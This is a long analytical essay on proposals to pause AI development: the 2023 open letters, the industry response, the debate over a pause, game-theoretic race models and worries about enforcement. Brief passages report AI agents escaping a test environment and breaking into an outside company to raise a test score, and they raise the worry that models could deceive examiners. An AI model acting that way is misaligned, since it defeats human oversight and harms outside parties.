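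Other critics worried that a pause would help rivals abroad. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed it "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. The first argument applies only to a short pause, not to one lasting until developers could prove their systems safe.

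Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with states using force if necessary to maintain it.

### Musk's new company

Critics soon had reason to suspect that Musk, the most famous signatory, had a commercial motive. He had helped found OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018. On 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, he incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada, according to Verdict. In April the Financial Times reported that he was seeking investors for an AI start-up and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors. He publicly launched the company as xAI in July, Fortune (2023) reported. His foundation was also the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

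The pause would have benefited any company behind OpenAI, including a newcomer, whatever its founder believed about the risks. The Future of Life Institute cited an estimate that OpenAI had used about eight times as much compute for GPT-4 as Google had used for the next-largest model. A ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would therefore have constrained OpenAI immediately, while other developers could have continued until they matched GPT-4.

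None of this proves that Musk signed in bad faith. He had been warning about AI for years, and he could have sincerely wanted the AI race to stop while preparing to compete in it. The Future of Life Institute says that its staff and the experts they consulted wrote the letter, and that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. Within days, by the institute's count, the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, very few of whom had any prospect of building a rival to GPT-4. Musk had a serious conflict of interest, but that doesn't affect whether the letter's argument was sound.

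### What the companies did

No leading company agreed to pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all continued their experiments, according to Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as its existing plan and made no promise to the institute. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2, which anyone who accepted its licence could download.

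GPT-4 was still the strongest model on the market when the six months ended in late September, but this was because rivals needed time to catch up with OpenAI, not because companies had held back. The letter concerned the training of new models, which can go on for months before the public sees a result. Outsiders could not check what any laboratory was training, so they could not have confirmed a pause even if one had taken place.

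Reiner believed the companies had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. But in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), published two months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute found "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought competition had intensified.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

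Company heads who had ignored the letter were willing to sign something much shorter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Having learned from the forged signatures in March, the organisers confirmed every name by email or personal contact.

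The statement named no policy because the organisers wanted to unite people who disagreed about what to do. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times (*AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*) that a list of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". The organisers also wanted to make the subject easier to raise. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

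The May statement gave much clearer evidence of what its signatories believed, because they had all endorsed one claim about extinction. Someone who signed the March letter might have wanted a pause, a regulator or a newspaper headline. But the May statement didn't commit its signatories to anything, so Altman could sign it and continue to train models as before. Hendrycks himself became an adviser to Musk's xAI that summer.

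Some of the earlier critics repeated their objection. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the history of technology gives people more reason to fear those who control a technology than the technology itself. The Center for AI Safety tried to win such critics over by pointing out, in *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, that some policies would reduce several risks at once. Its example was making developers legally liable for any harm their systems cause, from copyright infringement to chemical weapons.

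The Future of Life Institute supported the statement, which contained no policies, and proposed its own. It called for treaties like those on nuclear and biological weapons, and for an international agency like the one for atomic energy. At the national level, it wanted developers' safety measures audited before large training runs, and government approval required before the most capable systems were deployed. It also wanted governments to ban open publication of the most powerful models unless they met strict safety requirements, and it repeated its call for a pause. These proposals went well beyond the March letter and would have given governments and an international agency more control over AI. The restriction on open publication could also have strengthened the few companies able to meet the requirements.

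A year after the letter, the institute's executive director judged in *The Pause Letter* that the voluntary approach had failed (Aguirre, 2024). He wrote that the companies had admitted the danger and then, if anything, sped up. He welcomed the first government measures on AI but thought that the technology had advanced faster than the rules. In his view, the companies had shown that they cared most about speed and their own competitive advantage, so lawmakers would have to impose safety. The evidence is equally consistent with the institute's own suggestion in 2023 that the laboratories would like to pause but feared losing ground to one another, a fear that no company could have removed by acting alone. Both explanations support Aguirre's conclusion that a request was not enough. Amodei, who signed the May statement and by 2026 wanted to slow AI development himself, still thought that a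 pause had made little sense in 2023.

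## Would a pause lower the risk, and would rivals keep to it?

Even people who think AI could destroy civilisation disagree about whether a pause would make that less likely. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate among some of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Scott Alexander summarised the arguments in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Many participants had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause it called for. The participants instead debated longer pauses, better-timed pauses, or no pause.

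David Manheim, one of the participants, concluded that they mostly shared the same values and disagreed about predictions. People who expected developers to align AI without great difficulty opposed a pause, while most of those who expected alignment to be very difficult were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Some of those predictions are easier to judge three years later.

### Time for research, institutions and public choice

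Delay alone does not make AI safer. Supporters of a pause mainly want the time for safety research, and in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much that research would have to achieve. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its compute among customers, research on stronger AI systems and research on safety, and what it learns about safety makes every later system less dangerous. The starting figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development.

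Gan modelled ten ways safety research might work. A pause that moved the freed compute into safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. But if safety research achieved nothing, slowing development enough to use up a year's lead raised the chance by 5.4 points, because people would live longer alongside each dangerous model. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

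Others wanted time to build institutions. Manheim proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small models with little scrutiny and examine frontier models closely. Alexander expected such an agency to be far too cautious, as he thinks US drug and nuclear regulators are, but found that tolerable if the alternative might be extinction. A regulator would be much less useful if a model could deceive its examiners or escape during testing. That worry was largely theoretical in 2023, but OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test environment.

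Holly Elmore, who was leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office, wanted campaigners to appeal directly to the public. She thought most people in Western countries disliked AI and would vote to stop it if asked. A six-month pause would hardly be long enough for a parliament to debate a law. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, allows much more time. In this "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 so that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the world is ready when it comes.

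The economy would still roughly double every year during that decade, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Governments would be making decisions about superintelligence during the greatest economic upheaval in history.

### Better models to study, and worse people to build them

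Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the fullest case against a pause in the 2023 debate. Alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a real model, seeing where it fails and correcting it. Belrose argued that a cap at the level of GPT-4 would stop them from studying the models they most needed to study. Before capable language models existed, theorists had worked largely from first principles, and Belrose thought this had led the field into unproductive lines of research from which it had still not fully recovered.

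The replies in 2023 were that some of the early theory had held up well and that GPT-4 still offered plenty to study. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked told him it gave them all the work they could handle. Later events support Belrose on one point, since nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how an agent breaks into an outside company to raise its test score. GPT-4 could not have done it. But Belrose's essay also argued that alignment was going well, and agents that behave like this count against that claim.

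The argument is also weaker against a pause today, because researchers would still have models far more capable than GPT-4. Some useful work needs no new models. A researcher whom Tom Reed interviewed in 2026 argued that experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence "from below", and wants more theory to fill the gap. The campaign group PauseAI seeks an indefinite pause, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes approving particular training runs if their safety can be assured. That would let researchers study larger systems, but somebody would have to judge a model's safety before it existed, and the research is supposed to make that judgment possible.

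Belrose's other main objection was that development would move to less careful people. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries that had not paused. Researchers who cared least about safety would be the first to move to those countries, and the governments there would encourage them in the hope of overtaking everyone else. The companies that obeyed the pause would tend to be the cautious ones.

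PauseAI wants an international treaty, backed by sanctions and in extreme cases by force. It expects governments to find secret projects by tracking chip sales, since a frontier training run needs a special building and a great deal of electricity. It also thinks a criminal group would need at least another decade to train a model that large companies could already train. These arguments are good for private laboratories but much less convincing for a powerful state, which can build its own data centres and may eventually make its own chips.

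PauseAI concedes that a national pause, or an international one with poor enforcement, might turn out worse than no pause. It tries to avoid this by being clear and consistent about what it wants, but a campaign cannot control which parts of its proposal a legislature adopts. A treaty would also have to become stricter over time, because a dangerous model will need fewer chips as methods improve. Alexander expected that one day a laptop would be enough. Belrose and another participant, Matthew Barnett, feared that enforcement this strict would lead to tyranny.

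Pessimism about a treaty is still a weak reason not to seek one. Alexander pointed out that a government can negotiate and then sign only if enough others do, so negotiating need not put it at a disadvantage. A 2026 report from IFP, an American think tank, similarly recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of checking compliance.

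### Overhang

An overhang consists of chips and methods that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Gan cites research that found that compute for AI training has grown roughly fourfold a year since the early 2010s. If the compute available for the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year during a pause, a company able to train a model with 10²⁶ operations at the start of a six-month pause could use 2 × 10²⁶ at the end. The jump would be fourfold after a one-year pause and sixteenfold after a two-year pause.

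The jump after a pause takes the company only to where it would have been without one, but it gets there in one step, so nobody has studied the models in between. That danger would be serious after a pause of several years that ended overnight. It is minor after a six-month pause, because a doubling of compute is small beside the eightfold difference that the Future of Life Institute cited between GPT-4 and the next-largest model.

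Belrose used a slower rate, based only on the price of computing. The performance that a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years, which implies a sixteenfold gain over a decade but only about 15% over six months. Most of the fourfold annual growth must therefore come from elsewhere, mainly from companies spending more on chips and training for longer. They might well spend less during a pause because they would have no new frontier models to train, though they would still want chips to serve customers with existing models.

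Limiting chip production as well would shrink the jump. If the stock of AI chips grew by half each year instead of quadrupling, a two-year pause would leave a jump of 2.25 times instead of 16. If the stock did not grow at all, only better methods would add to the overhang, but a two-year pause would still leave a fourfold jump if researchers learned to get twice as much from each operation every year. PauseAI supports limits on both chips and methods but admits that methods are harder to police.

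Governments could also lift the pause gradually. After a six-month pause, they could let the cap on training compute rise sixfold a year while the available compute grew fourfold a year. Companies would then catch up over about 20 months instead of immediately. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this, because they would feel pressure to lift the pause all at once if a rival progressed. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, said the United States might notice that China was catching up and abandon the pause, and its companies would then use all their accumulated compute. PauseAI answers that nobody should restart until they know how to build AI safely, but in saying so it assumes that the pause would survive such pressure.

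Gan's model gives a reason to worry less about rapid progress after a pause. In the model, danger comes partly from each month that a risky AI system is in use and partly from each advance to a stronger one. A company that resumes with more compute moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so it spends less time at each. In the scenario, going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if researchers learned nothing in the meantime. A 12-month pause that began after about month 13 would raise it, because the AI in use during the pause would already be dangerous.

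This result assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one covering the same ground. Belrose would reject that assumption, and argues against overhang entirely on the grounds that people need time to notice and correct mistakes between one model and the next. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could add to the risk if danger rises more steeply with speed.

### Pausing late, with a lead to spend

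Several participants in the 2023 debate preferred to wait until dangerous AI was close, then pause for as long as the leader could without losing its lead. Alexander called this a surgical pause. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. Researchers would spend that time studying the most advanced models, from which they would probably learn the most. The leading company could even pause alone.

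Nobody knows how close the danger is or how long the lead is. Alexander's two-year lead was only an illustration, and current estimates are much shorter. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. It also thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That makes sense if the rival advances mainly by copying, because it would have less and less left to copy and would have to rely on its own slower research.

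Gan calculates that for a six-month lead to last twelve months after a halt, about 80% of the rival's progress would have to come from copying the leader. If the rival did nearly all its own research, the lead would last only about six months. A government planning to pause while ahead would therefore need to know how much of its rival's progress was original, and underestimating that share would be the most dangerous mistake.

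Judging how close the danger is may be even harder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom nevertheless makes a detailed case for waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that safety research progresses moderately until developers have a system capable of human-level general intelligence. Research then speeds up for weeks or months because researchers can finally test the real system, stays fast for about another year, and slows down as they use up the easier ideas. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is to reach that system quickly, then pause for a few months or a few years before deploying it widely.

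Whether an early or a late pause is better depends largely on when safety research is most productive. Gan's basic scenario assumes that researchers learn at a constant rate, which favours an early pause because lessons learned sooner protect people for longer. A late pause can be better if more capable models make safety research more productive. Amodei thinks current models already do, which would favour waiting, but nobody has measured how much of what researchers learn from these models will still apply to superintelligence.

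Bostrom's preference for short delays also comes from considering only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, many from illnesses that superintelligence might cure. If success extended the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Bostrom notes in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay, because those generations would lose far more from extinction than from a delay of a few years.

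PauseAI follows a rule, which it attributes to Stuart Russell, that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as though it were the earliest possible one. It adds that a treaty takes years to negotiate, so campaigners cannot wait for clear signs of danger before they begin. Bostrom, however, warns that if a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when they need to. Preparing now for a later pause would reduce both problems, but somebody would still have to decide when to start the pause.

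In 2023, Alexander was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause, but favoured a strong pause only if other countries joined. In July 2026 he backed Plan A, a small part of which he wrote, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The plan centres on a joint regulatory regime with China, so it includes the international participation he had required for a strong pause.

### Why states race, and when they might stop

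*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, disputes the usual argument against a pause, that states face a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever their rivals do. Whether the essay is right depends on what each state stands to gain and lose, and researchers have built models to find out.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, and if it fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are.

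If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, each of *n* teams does best by choosing a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When µ and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), the chance is zero.

In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two enemies can see each other's skill, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Its level of safety then equals its lead divided by *e*. A leader that paused alone, lost half its lead and then returned to the race would therefore be half as safe as before, unless it had learned during the pause how to be safe without losing speed.

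Armstrong and his co-authors gave the teams in their model no way to agree on a halt. They also assumed that a team bitterly hostile to its rivals regards a disaster as no worse than losing, so it has little reason to be careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. Two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. Losing control of superintelligence gives both states a loss of *C*, which can be many times greater than the value of winning.

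In the paper's model, a state that pauses develops superintelligence slowly, with no risk of losing control. A state that races and wins keeps control with probability *s*. The paper sets *s* at 0.85, which implies a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. If σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the odds become about four and a half times better. If the two states are otherwise equal, the one that races has an 82% chance of winning.

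Each state will keep to a pause that its rival is keeping if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, *q* is 0.5 and *W* is 1, so *C* must be at least 1.59. Losing control must therefore be at least 1.59 times as far below losing the race as winning is above it. Most people who fear extinction would put it far higher. But a state will pause while its rival races only if *C* is at least 8.86.

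Suppose that both states put *C* at 3. Each then faces these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| State races | 0.327 | −0.025 |

A state does better to pause if its rival pauses (a payoff of 0.500, against 0.327 for racing) and to race if its rival races (−0.025, against −0.185 for pausing). A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this case Trust, and it has the same structure as the stag hunt that Carlsmith described. If *C* is below 1.59, both states race, which they call Preemption. If *C* is above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

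The result is different in an unequal race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is still 3. The leader then does better to pause even if the follower races. But the follower does better to race against a paused leader, because the danger is worth raising its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this Subversion. It is a problem for any plan in which a country ahead of its rivals proposes a halt, because the follower will keep to the deal only if it fears catastrophe more than the leader does.

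The thresholds are sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals falls from 1.59 to 0.76. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that *W* is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.81.

The assumption that a pause removes all risk matters even more. If winning after a pause still carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would rise to about 2.7. If the chance stayed at 15%, no value of *C* would be high enough, because a state that paused would give up its chance of winning without gaining any safety. So states have a selfish reason to keep to a pause only if they believe the extra time will make AI safer.

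The authors argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume. They cite the open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have created since November 2023. These suggest that concern has grown, but no government has revealed how it weighs losing control against losing to a rival. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The algebra follows from their assumptions, but this affiliation is a reason to check the assumptions themselves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reached a compatible result. It found that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

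### How long an agreement could last

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses only once, so the model doesn't cover what happens if a state cheats halfway through a pause. Gan (2026) examines this case in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the main example, two countries get payoffs of 2.5 each if both pause and 1.0 each if both race. If one advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

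If inspections uncover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%, so an agreement could hold with quite imperfect inspections. But at that chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so its rival would be relying heavily on having judged its motives correctly.

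In Gan's game, a player caught cheating ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. If the penalty left it with nothing, a 22% chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would succeed under Plan A at less than 10%, and concludes that a country would not think it worth trying. A reader replied on the project's blog that China might gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. This objection is strongest if China cares more about its position relative to the United States than about the danger to both.

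The agreement gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. In the example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. But compute keeps growing during the pause, and a cheat could use all of it. A follower that started cheating after a year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors would have to work ever faster to leave the leader time to respond. From about month 19, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. If they cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, but if they cost twice as much, it would not be worth signing.

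Gan admits that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control, so these dates are only illustrations. Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any of them and would need much cheaper inspections, heavier penalties or a slower supply of chips.

The gains from a longer pause are also uncertain. In the model, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. Both figures assume that the danger ends once the first country reaches AI that surpasses top experts, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%. In that case, an agreement that covered only the pause would achieve very little, and the two countries would also have to agree on how to develop AI safely afterwards.

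Growing compute causes both the hardware overhang and the shrinking time to respond to cheating. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, companies would have no extra hardware to use when the pause ended, and the time the follower needs to catch up would stop falling. The countries would then have to control chip factories as well as training runs.

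## The argument that an enforced pause leads to centralised control

Whoever controls every chip factory and every large training run has great power over everyone else, and may not want to give it up. Critics fear that enforcing a pause would end in tyranny, probably under a world authority. Their argument has five steps:

1. A lasting pause must bind everyone, because one country or company outside it could build the dangerous model.
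2. Better methods keep reducing the training compute that a dangerous model needs.
3. Enforcement must therefore reach ever smaller developers.
4. Reaching them all takes worldwide monitoring, and force against those who refuse.
5. Such power may become permanent, and the people who hold it may abuse it.

Some of the most determined supporters of a halt accept much of this. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME the week the Future of Life Institute's letter became public, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and to track every GPU sold. He wanted them to set a ceiling on training compute and lower it over the years as algorithms improved, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to bomb it, and that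 nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war. He thought the necessary safety research could easily take 30 years. But he asked for agreements between states, not a world government, so he and the critics disagree partly about what such agreements would turn into.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

Suppose any model trained with 10²⁶ operations is dangerous, and governments forbid training runs of that size. If better methods cut the number of operations needed to build the same model by two-thirds each year, the cap must fall at the same rate. After five years it would be 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³.

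If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer needs about 29,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Five years later, about 120 chips could produce an equally dangerous model in the same time. A site with 29,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small town and is hard to hide, but 120 chips would fit in a server room.

The real rate is uncertain. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher of the same surname) cited an estimate in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months, or fallen roughly 2.5-fold a year. According to the economist Robin Hanson's *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen much faster, by about tenfold a year over the last four years, though the true rate could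 be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. This is the cost of using AI, which also falls when chips get cheaper. Training compute may well fall more slowly, so the last row below is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cap after five years | Chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as in computer vision | About 10²⁴ | Just under 300, for 100 days |
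| Threefold | About 4 × 10²³ | About 120, for 100 days |
| Tenfold, as in Hanson's estimate for the cost of answers | 10²¹ | One, for about a month |

Barnett estimated that 10²⁴ operations cost around $1 million in 2023, so a run of 10²⁶ would have cost about $100 million. He noted that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If methods also improved threefold each year, the same model would cost about $100,000 after five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a pause could allow smaller models, perhaps with some oversight. But if the cap fell over time, a model small enough to be legal one year might be illegal two years later.

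A threefold yearly fall could not continue for all of Yudkowsky's 30 years. It would bring the cap down to about 5 × 10¹¹ operations, which the chip in this example performs in about a millisecond, and nobody could train a dangerous model that quickly. Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to argue that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. At a threefold yearly fall, developers would reach that level in just over four years.

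If methods stopped improving at that point, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 300 chips. That would be a large task, but closer to regulating an industry than to spying on every household. Barnett thought that costs could fall further, because the brain did not evolve to be cheap to manufacture. If one chip were enough, enforcement would have to reach private homes. Nobody knows which of these is true, and the argument that an enforced pause leads to tyranny depends heavily on the answer.

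A pause might slow research into better algorithms, since researchers could no longer test them in the largest training runs. Barnett expected this effect to be small, because most progress on algorithms comes from small experiments and published ideas. Stopping that progress would take "an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. Some supporters of a halt do want to ban this research.

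He was less convincing about hardware. He supposed that an international ban made chips 1,000% more expensive, and argued that progress in hardware might bring the price back down within a decade. Reversing an elevenfold increase requires about three and a half halvings, which would take seven to ten years at the historical rate. But that rate depends on companies building better factories and selling the chips, which they could hardly keep doing if governments had banned their products.

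Hanson also expects an AI regulator to widen its remit. He sees no natural boundary between AI and other software, and regulatory agencies often expand even when the technology and public opinion stay the same. An AI agency might end up regulating most computer hardware and software.

Governments could avoid lowering the cap by regulating only the most capable models at any given time. Everyone could then use former frontier models, and newer models might help to contain them. Hanson replies that if the rules held back the leading developers, more and more others would catch up with the regulated level. This is a good objection to a halt but a weaker one to pacing, because the leaders would keep advancing and governments could raise the regulated level to match.

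### Policing a dangerous technology

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known account of why a technology might require extreme control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not quite a black ball, because making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

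Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

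Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect civilisation against such inventions in general. States would need the means to stop almost any dangerous act before it happened, and some form of global governance would have to make every state cooperate. To show how far the policing might go, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world income. He compares a state that refused to take part because it valued privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, since both endanger everyone else.

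Bostrom explicitly offers no overall judgment on this, though critics sometimes read it as a proposal. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* calls his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", and a commenter replied that Bostrom goes on to discuss the dangers of surveillance and global governance. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress could end permanently, because no country would be free to try anything else. He also suggests starting with much narrower measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain biology laboratories.

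Critics apply Bostrom's paper to a pause, but the two cases differ. The surveillance he describes is meant to make it safe for research to continue, whereas a pause would use surveillance to stop research. It is also meant to prevent acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city. Training a powerful AI model is profitable, and many people think it is good. The police would therefore face far more offenders, some of them rich or backed by governments, and the pause would fail unless the police had even greater powers than Bostrom describes.

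Barnett pointed out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although nearly all governments lose revenue to them, and argued that the reward for breaking an AI pause would be much greater. He thought a country developing AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He therefore argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government, perhaps created by war, and plausibly a "global police state", though he called this conclusion uncertain. He also feared that the damage would outlast the pause, as communist rule still influences how people vote in eastern Germany.

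In the same debate, Belrose argued that a global pause was unlikely to happen and would be harmful if it did. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if such a pause succeeded, and regarded permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

Control could go to a single superpower instead of a world authority. Bostrom notes that one superpower could become strong enough to impose a solution on all other countries in an emergency. Those countries would have even less say than under an international body.

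### Would people accept it?

Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not a remote possibility, since about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. But each of those governments rules only one country, and extending such rule to the whole world would require democracies to submit to it or lose a war.

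Stein-Perlman's reply gives reason to think that tyranny is less likely, but also that a long pause is less likely to succeed. Voters who would refuse the necessary policing would end the pause when small developers became dangerous. Barnett had allowed for this, and thought his argument counted against an indefinite pause whether it showed that the pause was impossible or terrible.

Enforcement of a pause could also expand gradually, so voters might never face a single choice between a pause and a police state. Bostrom thinks a society could drift into near-total surveillance because each new way of collecting information is cheap and convenient. A pause could likewise begin with inspections of data centres in its first year, add registration of smaller clusters in its third and extend to searches of private computers in its tenth. Voters in a democracy with free elections and courts could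 still stop this, but people in an autocracy might not be able to, and an international agreement would give their government a respectable reason to search their computers.

### Must a pause be indefinite?

The case against an indefinite pause does not necessarily apply to a short one. If the cap fell threefold in a year, a one-year pause would end with a cap of about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching it in 100 days would still take nearly 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example, so inspectors would not need to look for small developers. A short pause might also deliver much of the benefit of a long one. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, guessed in a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would achieve about half as much as a ten-year one. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a long moratorium, which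 would need unprecedented international cooperation, from measures to slow AI, which countries could adopt without a worldwide consensus.

Critics doubt that a short pause would stay short. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, under legal restrictions with no fixed end. He described three ways this could happen. Governments might ban the technology outright, as many have done with human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power stations. Finally, governments might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could comply. Building a nuclear power station is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has barely grown since 1990.

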